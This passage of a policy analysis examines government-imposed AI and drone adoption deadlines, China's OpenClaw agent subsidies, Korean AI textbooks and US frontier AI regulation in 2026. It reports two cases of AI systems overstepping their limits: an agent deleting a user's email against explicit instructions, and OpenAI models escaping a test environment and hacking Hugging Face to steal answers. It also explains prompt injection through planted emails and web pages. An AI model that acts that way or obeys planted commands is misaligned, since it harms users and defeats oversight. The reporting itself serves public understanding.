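| 2000 defense act | A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Army fell far short |
| 2012 FAA act | Final rule on small drones | August 2014 | June 2016 |
| 2012 FAA act | Safe integration | September 2015 | FAA still working on it in 2026 |
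| 2024 FAA act | Proposed rule on flights out of sight | September 2024 | August 2025 |
| 2025 executive order | Final rule on those flights | February 2026 | Missed |
| 2024 FAA act | Final rule on those flights | December 7, 2026 | Under review four days before |

Drone companies were making these flights before the government had a rule for them. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the FAA had granted over 1,000 waivers for them, and that most relied on ADS-B, a system in which crewed aircraft broadcast their GPS positions and drones receive the signals. A rule would spare companies from applying case by case. Congress was therefore hurrying the regulator on behalf of companies that were already flying.

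General aviation groups and drone companies still disagree about how drones should avoid collisions, because gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to broadcast their position. The general aviation groups told GAO that the safest choice for now would be ADS-B plus a second system, such as a camera, microphone or radar. Drone companies considered ADS-B the more effective tool, and some of those interviewed warned that extra equipment adds weight, which can reduce safety.

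The proposed rule would partly address this problem by changing who must give way. Today a small drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position would in some circumstances have to yield to the drone. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft using airports and heliports, busy controlled airspace, and the most densely populated areas. The rule would let companies expand before drones can reliably detect every aircraft, but it would move some of the risk to pilots, who may not see a small drone in time to avoid it. In the model's terms, the builder's expected loss would fall while *H*, the total harm from a collision, would stay the same.

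The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January 2026. Daleo reports that some drone companies and crewed-aviation groups criticized the proposal over safety, right of way, equipment and the FAA's ability to enforce it. It is hard to call these companies more cautious than Congress, because Section 930 set the deadline for the rule but left most of the safety design to the FAA. A company could want the rule on time and still object to its contents.

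Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the rule could transform emergency response and deliveries, but that American leadership in autonomous aviation depends on getting the safety system right. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the coming rule a starting point for commercial growth. The FAA is still gathering evidence. In *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, Daleo (2026) describes new trials at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. They follow an earlier program that ended in 2025 after finding more problems to solve.

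## National adoption targets and the officials who must meet them

Congress had no simple way to punish the FAA for missing its drone deadlines. An adoption target can put much more pressure on officials who depend on their superiors for promotion, because they have to show that they are contributing to it. Grants, launch events and installation counts are easy to show, but safe use is harder because an avoided accident leaves no visible result.

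### China's "AI Plus" targets

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published "AI Plus," a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer spending, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions. The plan also calls for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

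The plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. If the figure counts people, 70% means about 980 million users within 28 months. Counting devices would make the target much easier to meet, because the plan's examples include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, which many people would have bought anyway. Without a set measure, officials can easily claim to have met the target, but they also cannot tell when their city has done enough.

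The plan calls for risk monitoring and emergency response, and for government offices to adopt AI "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion." But these safety provisions contain no numbers, and the plan closes by instructing every region and department to produce "tangible results." It also calls for "fault tolerance" in AI trials. Chinese officials use that term for rules that excuse honest failures, so it would lower *a*, the share of blame that reaches an official in the earlier model.

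### Careers that depend on results

The idea that Chinese officials compete for promotion through economic results owes much to a 2005 article by the economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou. They followed provincial party secretaries and governors from 1979 to 1995 and found that leaders of faster-growing provinces were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's tenure mattered more than growth in the latest year.

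Later researchers dispute how far up the hierarchy this theory holds. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found in 2012 that growth did little to raise an official's rank in the Communist Party's Central Committee, where factional ties counted for more. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found in 2018 that economic results mattered more for the promotion of county leaders than of provincial ones. The theory is therefore better supported for the local governments that gave out AI subsidies in 2026 than for the provincial leaders Li and Zhou studied. Since 2013 the party has also told evaluators not to rank officials by growth alone, so ambitious officials may gain more from visibly supporting a national priority.

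Competition for promotion can push officials to adopt technology even when none of them gains from it. Suppose ten district leaders each have a 10% chance at one higher post. If only one launches an AI program, that leader's chance rises to 15%. If all ten launch one, each is back at 10% and they have spent the money. If one refuses while the other nine go ahead, that leader's chance might fall to 5%. Each leader therefore has a better chance of promotion by launching a program, whatever the others do and whether or not the program works.

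In Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*, an official in an eastern Chinese province said her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups, although she thought even the whole province had little foundation for an AI industry. She said officials had to talk about AI constantly, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind." A year earlier her government had frantically promoted the Chinese model DeepSeek, but her colleagues now mostly used ByteDance's Doubao.

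One official's account is limited evidence, but others have described the same weakness. The Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* reports that experts considered many projects combining AI with another industry superficial, and thought local governments short of money could slow the spread of AI.

### What OpenClaw does

OpenClaw, the agent that Chinese cities rushed to support in March 2026, did not exist when the State Council set its target. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as free software that anyone can modify. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes it as a "harness" with no AI model of its own. Users connect it to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Moonshot and usually pay for each token, the small unit of text that models process. OpenClaw supplies the instructions for breaking a goal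 into steps, the connections to other programs, and a memory of what the agent has done.

Someone who wants an agent to answer email has to let it read the inbox and send messages in their name. The agent needs access to the browser, the calendar and perhaps a payment card to book a flight. Ordinary security keeps these things apart so that a malicious web page can't reach the inbox. *OpenClaw* (Béchard, 2026) quotes a critic who said the product's value requires "punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building."

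The model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email in the same form, as text, so an attacker can put commands in an email or web page and the agent may obey them. This is called prompt injection. Gordon reports that attackers have tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. SlashGear's *The Hottest New AI Agent Is Here* adds that because the agent has a lasting memory, it can act on a planted instruction weeks later.

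An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes an employee responsible for operational safety at Meta's superintelligence lab who tested her agent on a simulated inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. Although she had repeatedly told it not to act without her confirmation, it began deleting her email at high speed. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent probably lost her instruction when the volume of email triggered a function that compresses its history. Most people who installed the software that spring were far less prepared than she was.

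### The offers from Longgang, Wuxi, Hefei and Changshu

Longgang, the Shenzhen district that is home to Huawei, published ten draft measures on March 7. The Longgang District Government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026) opens by stating that the measures carry out both Shenzhen's 2026–2027 action plan for AI businesses and the State Council's national "AI Plus" initiative. "OPC" stands for "one-person company," a business that a single founder runs with AI tools. Officials liked the idea partly because unemployment was a worry in a slowing economy, so career incentives were not their only reason to act.

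Other local governments followed within days. The sums in the table come from Longgang's own text, Zhang's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*, and Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*. Ten million yuan was about $1.4 million.

| Government | Largest sum per project or company | Money for putting agents into use |
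|---|---|---|
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | 10 million yuan, as an equity investment in a young one-person company | 40% of a company's spending on agents, up to 2 million yuan a year |
| Wuxi National Hi-Tech District | 5 million yuan for breakthroughs such as robots or automated inspection | Up to 1 million yuan for cloud platforms that install OpenClaw free |
| Hefei High-Tech Zone | 10 million yuan, including vouchers for computing | Access to healthcare, manufacturing and city services for testing agents |
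| Changshu | 6 million yuan for projects chosen under talent programs | Up to 3 million yuan for platforms that help developers adopt the tools |

Longgang's draft describes the 10 million yuan as an investment, for which the district would get a share of the company, though some news reports called it a grant. The subsidy for buying agents rewarded adoption more directly, since a company that spent 5 million yuan would get 2 million back. Longgang also offered 30% off a "lobster box," a storage device with the agent already installed (OpenClaw's logo is a red lobster, and Chinese users called running an agent "raising a lobster").

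Longgang's draft does not mention security. The closest it comes is a promise to anonymize the public data it opens to developers. Wuxi's draft was better because it included compliance measures. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six districts that issued draft packages within a single week and found that they used nearly the same policy tools, including free installation, computing subsidies and support for one-person companies. The promotion contest would produce this pattern, but so would officials copying a neighbor's policy to save time.

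Installation events were the most visible part of the campaign. On March 6 nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen while its engineers installed OpenClaw on their laptops. The Standard reported that thousands attended a training session run by a research center under Shenzhen's health commission. On March 14 Longgang held an "OpenClaw conference" with Moonshot, whose engineers installed the software for free and gave out trial access to Moonshot's own version, Kimi Claw.

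Shenzhen's Futian district used an AI agent in its own offices. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the agent, a localized version of OpenClaw, reviewed seven types of document for people changing their health permits and gave staff an opinion within minutes, while a manual check could take a working day. This was more cautious than installing OpenClaw on a laptop, because the agent ran on the government's existing cloud security and staff still made the decisions.

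### Steinberger's warning and the companies that ignored it

SlashGear reported that Steinberger had told CNBC that OpenClaw was a hobbyist, open-source project not meant for nontechnical users. SpaceDaily reported that he urged extreme caution and advised non-experts to avoid it. The Chinese campaign was bringing it to retirees and office workers.

OpenClaw was hard to install at the time. Users had to register with a model provider, arrange payment and type commands into a text window, which kept out many of the people Steinberger was worried about. The districts subsidized free installation, which removed this accidental test of competence without teaching users how to set permissions or recognize an attack.

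Steinberger did not oppose rapid adoption in general. By March he had joined OpenAI, and a column in Taipei Times (2026) reports that he suggested the United States could learn from China's speed. His warning is still fairly good evidence of what he thought about the software, because he gave it away and had little to gain from caution that could only slow the project that had made him famous.

China's cloud companies had much more to gain. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu embraced OpenClaw or a version of it. Every installation created a customer for their servers or models, and a bad one would mostly damage the user's own files and accounts. In the earlier model, they had a large *b* and a small *L*. Investors also rewarded some AI companies, and shares in MiniMax, a model developer, rose 27.4% in less than a week. The districts were therefore pushing adoption harder than the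 software's creator, but they were allied with the companies that sold it in China.

Central agencies were more cautious. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had already warned that improper use of OpenClaw could expose people to cyberattacks and data breaches. On March 11, four days after Longgang's draft, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies had been warned against installing it on work devices. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* observed that Beijing had issued no unified policy and seemed to be tacitly allowing local experiments while worrying about cybersecurity.

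Detailed guidance came after the installation events. National standards officials consulted on draft security guidelines from March 31 to April 15 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents*, 2026). On April 17, about six weeks after the March crowds began using their agents, the national cyber emergency team issued an advisory on deploying the software securely (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment*, 2026).

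### After the craze

Some harm followed. Engineers who had charged about 500 yuan to install OpenClaw were soon charging to remove it, and Taipei Times described a small industry that recovered accidentally deleted files. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) reported that a backlash from people calling themselves "lobster victims" had prompted regulators to act. None of these accounts gives the number of victims or links them to subsidized installations, so the extent of the damage is unknown. Most of it was probably private, such as a lost folder, and so gave district officials little to fear.

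Cost seems to have put off more users than danger did. Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) translates a blogger's estimate that tokens cost 30 to 80 yuan a month for a cheap Chinese model, tens or even hundreds of yuan a day for serious work, and hundreds a day for the best American models. The subsidies for companies did not reduce these bills for ordinary people. China had more OpenClaw installations than the US in March, but by September the US had more, according to Capelouto's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026).

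OpenClaw also declined outside China. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that weekly downloads on the main distribution site peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and fell back to their level before the boom. Some users left after Anthropic stopped letting them run OpenClaw on its subscriptions, which doubled their costs. Many users in China had also switched to domestic versions that they thought safer. Those users still count as people with agents, so OpenClaw's decline is weak evidence about progress toward the 70% target.

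Version 2.0, released on August 31 after Steinberger's team spent two months rebuilding the software, made installation simple and added security features. Longgang had begun offering to remove the installation barrier almost six months earlier, so the district was ahead of the builder by roughly that long. In the meantime, Steinberger was dealing with security incidents every day and said he no longer used OpenClaw himself.

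Longgang took comments until April 6 on its draft, which was to apply for three years from a date left blank. It is unclear whether the district put the measures into force, or how much any of the four governments paid out. Later policies still supported one-person companies but were less tied to a single product. In July, Jiangsu, the province that contains Wuxi and Changshu, issued its own support measures. The summary in Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026) includes security safeguards and doesn't name OpenClaw. The Dongcheng District Government's *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施*, a draft from central Beijing, would pay half of a company's computing or model costs, up to 1 million yuan, for whatever AI tools it chose, so the company could drop a faulty product without losing the subsidy.

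### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's Ministry of Education set the target for adopting AI digital textbooks and could require schools to buy them. The education minister, Lee Ju-ho, announced the textbooks in 2023, saying they would adjust lessons to each pupil and report progress to the teacher. Schools were to start using them in March 2025 for mathematics, English and computing, beginning with four grades, and the ministry planned to cover most subjects by 2028. As minister in 2011, Lee had promised to put the whole curriculum into digital textbooks by 2015, but the country missed that target.

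The lawmaker Kang Kyung-sook later compared the timetable with that of an ordinary paper textbook. The AI textbook was more complicated but got half as much time overall.

| Stage | Paper textbook | AI textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 18 months | 12 months |
| Government review | 9 months | 3 months |
| Preparation in schools | 6 months | 3 months |

In November 2024, about three months before term began, the ministry approved 76 of the 146 textbooks publishers had submitted. Teachers' unions objected that their members had too little time and training to use the books. Earlier that year, more than 50,000 people, many of them parents worried about screen time, had signed a petition asking the government to postpone the project. The ministry compromised by dropping Korean language from the plan and delaying other subjects, but it kept the March date.

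The National Assembly then slowed the government down, which legislators in most of the other cases did not do. On December 26, 2024, it passed a bill to reclassify the products as supplementary "educational material," which schools do not have to use. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, vetoed the bill in January. The ministry nevertheless made adoption voluntary for the first year, and about 4,100 schools, or 37%, took part. Nearly every school in Daegu adopted the products, while fewer than one in ten did in Sejong, which suggests that local education chiefs influenced the choice more than teachers' judgments did.

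Teachers and pupils complained of technical delays, factual mistakes and extra work. There is little evidence on whether pupils learned more, because some classes used the products for only four months and the ministry had not run a long trial first. In August 2025, after a new president who had promised the change took office, the Assembly again stripped the products of textbook status, and this time the law took effect. The number of schools using them fell to about 2,100 in the second term, partly because schools lost the dedicated funding and partly because of what teachers thought of the products.

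The publishers took nearly the opposite position from Steinberger. By their own count, they had invested about 800 billion won (some $570 million), or more than 10 billion won for each approved textbook, because the ministry had promised them a national market. When adoption became voluntary, several publishers sued. Whatever they had thought of the timetable in 2023, by 2025 they were the mandate's strongest defenders. A short government deadline can make a hesitant builder eager, because a company that has already invested loses its money if the deadline slips.

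### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

The British government used a milder form of pressure. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted 48 of its 50 recommendations in full and two in part. The plan proposed a "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach for public services, in which departments would look for promising tools, test them quickly, and spread the ones that worked. It did not require a set percentage of schools or hospitals to use AI by a given year. Its clearest numerical commitment was to expand publicly owned computing power at least twentyfold by 2030.

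Two months later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examined whether departments were ready. It reported that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems in 2024 were outdated "legacy" technology, and that about a third of the 72 riskiest ones still had no money for repairs. Such systems often can't supply the data AI tools need in usable form. In its own review in January 2026, the government counted 38 of the 50 actions as met, but an action can count as met once a department has set up a team or published guidance, even if no one has received a better service.

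Trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant looked more or less successful depending on what they measured. In 2025 the government announced that 20,000 civil servants who tried it had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimates. In a separate trial at the Department for Business and Trade, users also reported saving time, mostly on written work, but the department's evaluation found no firm evidence that they had become more productive. A minister who wants to expand the tool's use can accurately cite the 26-minute figure. The pilot stage still lets officials stop the rollout because of the second evaluation, an option that neither Longgang's subsidies nor Korea's March deadline provided.

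## What frontier AI companies asked for and what governments did

The American government has set no adoption target for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It influences them mainly through what it asks developers to do before a release and whether it lets the states ask for more. Since March 2025, developers have told Washington what they want on both points, often disagreeing with one another.

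### The AI Action Plan

In their March 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan, the companies combined arguments about China with specific requests. OpenAI also offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. The table compares the main requests with the plan released on July 23.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
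| A right to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Made no recommendation |
| Federal testing for national security risks | Anthropic | Supported evaluations by a Commerce Department center |
| Tighter export controls on AI chips | Anthropic | Proposed better enforcement |
| More electricity and faster permits | All three | Agreed |

The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* also lists support for open-source AI, workforce retraining and biosecurity measures. The plan gave most builders much of what they wanted and didn't press any of them to release a product they were holding back.

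The administration loosened chip exports faster than Anthropic advised. About a week before the plan appeared, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume selling its H20 chip to China. Anthropic objected to the sales, but Nvidia, also a builder of the technology, had lobbied for them.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times essay that June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument." He accepted that conflicting state laws could burden companies, but he wanted Congress to pass a national standard first that required developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the dangers.

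Larger companies wanted the ban. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it, and OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in March. Lawmakers who supported the ban therefore wanted to move faster than Anthropic advised, but they were on the same side as most of its competitors.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the ban and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted with the majority, which fits Weaver's observation that politicians avoid blame by joining the winning side.

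The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws, with an executive order in December 2025 and a legislative proposal in March 2026. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarizes the proposal as preempting state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies.

By then the companies' position was shifting. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill requiring safety reports from AI developers. California and New York already had similar laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called this approach "reverse federalism" and said enough big states with matching laws would "de facto create a national standard."

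This may be an example of the difficulty Hacker and Pierson described, because a company that endorses a state law may only have resigned itself to one. Axios reported that the leading developers still preferred a federal standard but knew it would be much harder to get. Either way, the administration was by then opposing a kind of law that two of the leading developers would accept. It seems to have tolerated their change of position, since SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) reported that the White House had given OpenAI approval to back state rules.

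### The testing order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and combine several of them into a working attack, but withheld it from the public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model, and officials began drafting an executive order on testing such models.

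The leading developers cooperated. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that the companies saw a partnership as a way to avoid harsher measures. The draft asked developers to submit their most capable models for federal review before release. SiliconANGLE described the review period as at least 90 days, and Fortune as up to 90. The difference would matter to a company with a launch date, but both described participation as voluntary.

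President Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead," according to Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had favored the testing system. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, called the president to object. So did Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Neither Kahn nor SiliconANGLE reported a position for Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

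Musk does not seem to have opposed testing itself, because a few weeks earlier the Commerce Department had announced agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft to test their powerful models. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would work as a license in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

China was only one of the reasons for the postponement, although it was the one Trump gave in public. Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg had also said they couldn't attend the ceremony, and Politico reported that this affected his decision. The postponement was more popular with part of the industry than with Republican voters. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, 79% of Republican voters favored government testing of models before release. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed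 a letter asking Trump to require such testing.

Trump signed a revised order in early June. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the models. The order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, "pre-clearance" or permits for AI models.

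That clause addressed half of Sacks's objection. It prevents officials from citing this order as authority to require a license, but it can't bind Congress, and a later president could replace the order.

Anthropic wanted much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that month, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and proposed that independent testers examine every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a release, as the FAA can keep an unsafe aircraft from flying.

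Amodei wanted stricter rules for AI in some areas but wanted the government to move faster in medicine. He was more worried that regulators would delay good drugs than that they would miss their risks, and he asked the FDA to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some tests.

### Who could use Mythos

Limiting access to Mythos Preview also had drawbacks, because the model could help defenders find flaws before criminals did. Anthropic had shared it with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies under a program called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic tried to admit more companies, the White House blocked the expansion on national security grounds, according to press reports that Kahn cites.

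In mid-May, 32 House members from both parties wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican behind the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, led the letter. The members asked for wider defensive access to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and asked whether the government could help software companies confirm and fix the flaws these models found. That help would be useful because wider access without more repairs would leave more known flaws unfixed.

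In its letter, Latta's group pushed for faster access than the White House did, but not faster than the builders wanted. Anthropic had already tried to widen access to its model, and people at the leading companies told Axios that they wanted defenders to get these tools more quickly. Latta's group asked only for access by defenders, so it didn't challenge Anthropic's decision to keep the dangerous model from the public.

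In June the government became stricter than Anthropic, which had by then released two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On June 12, less than two weeks after Trump signed an order disclaiming any power to license models, his administration issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both models. Anthropic disabled them for all users, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

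Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's models returned after several weeks.

The clause against licensing did not affect this, because it limited only the June order and export control is a separate power. For those weeks, officials decided who could use the models but did not publish the tests a model had to pass. In July Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as calling the approach "regulation without transparent or complete rules." Amodei had asked for a power to block releases, but only after an independent assessment and with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

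### Audits in exchange for preemption

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The draft defines a catastrophe as death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

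In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards on transparency, audits and whistleblower protection, which state attorneys general could enforce.

The 2025 ban would have lasted more than three times as long and put nothing in place of the state laws. Safety groups still attacked the new draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. His criticism is strongest if AI changes quickly, because states couldn't respond to a new danger in AI development until the three years were over. The draft would still impose legal duties on developers that the June order did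 not.

On July 23, House members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

### The appeal to pace the frontier

On July 28, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the possibility that AI systems will soon do much of the research that produces better AI. The signers warned that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement's website lists 1,171 signers, fewer than the figure in Nolan's (2026) title, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

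The signers signed as individuals, and many were senior. They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Meta AI's chief scientist. Amodei is the only chief executive among the 20 names at the top of the list. Meta's position was divided. Its chief scientist was asking for government help with pacing two months after Zuckerberg had lobbied against a voluntary review.

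The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier," but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later but didn't want a pause.

The signers said competition kept each company and each country from slowing down alone. A shared limit would help only if companies could check that rivals were obeying it, and the methods for doing so don't exist yet.

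The timing helped the appeal, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

On September 3, five state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but said the framework should not replace government action.

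These lawmakers were urging more caution than the companies were practicing, but the companies couldn't make the agreement they wanted without legal risk unless the federal government helped. Federal antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products, and a state legislature can't waive it.

Nine days later, Amodei (2026) made that point himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in might have been catastrophic if the models had been more capable.

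His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging." Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

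Musk and Altman both said publicly that they shared his concerns, and Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown.

### How Washington replied

The clearest official answers to the employees' appeal came after Amodei's essay. On September 13, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI, wins." The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium and warned that hurried regulation would make the United States lose the race to China (Duster 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

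Johnson rejected more than the builders had requested. Amodei hadn't asked for a moratorium, and he also wanted to stay ahead of China. The July statement had called for tools that would apply across countries, an attempt to answer the objection that a slowdown would let China catch up.

Sacks gave a better answer. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they faced huge product liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In the earlier model, this is a claim that the builders are cautious because *L*, their loss from an accident, is large. That could be true without making the danger any smaller, since a harmless product would create little liability.

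He was right that any company can slow down alone. But Amodei's second step was an agreement among competitors, where the government's permission matters. An administration that wanted to leave the decision to the companies could have offered them legal protection for a joint safety agreement, at little public expense.

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than the administration. A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the fall recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). On September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. A single senator can block such a request, and Cruz objected.

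Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges." His own SANDBOX Act would let one White House official overrule an agency that refused a waiver. Cruz also cited the race with China and the variety of state laws, but said he was working with senators of both parties on a bill about catastrophic risks. Missouri Republican Josh Hawley endorsed mandatory testing the same day. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any particular legislation.

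Johnson was speaking at the White House, where Trump had just hosted the heads of the AI companies for lunch. When asked why the public should trust them to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." He then published what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits.

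The accord gave Amodei something close to his first step, as he later acknowledged, but not his second. It makes "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely, so each signer still has to worry about what its rivals are doing. It also says that putting the steps into law may make sense "over time."

The table compares it with the year's other federal measures and Anthropic's own proposal.

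| Measure in 2026 | What developers would do | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft executive order, May | Submit top models for review about 90 days before release | No |
| Signed executive order, June | Offer the government early access | No |
| Anthropic's proposal, June | Pass independent tests for four dangers or risk a blocked release | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Publish safety frameworks and undergo audits | Yes |
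| Warner's bill, September | Give a federal board access 45 days before release, report incidents | Yes |
| White House accord, September | Keep internal controls and undergo independent audits | No |

Trump and his appointees chose the voluntary version each time, but the June 12 export order shows that they would still use compulsion when they saw a specific threat.

The United States also took some steps on the international part of the appeal. Bessent said in May that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and in September the White House announced steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't let them verify how fast a rival is training new models.

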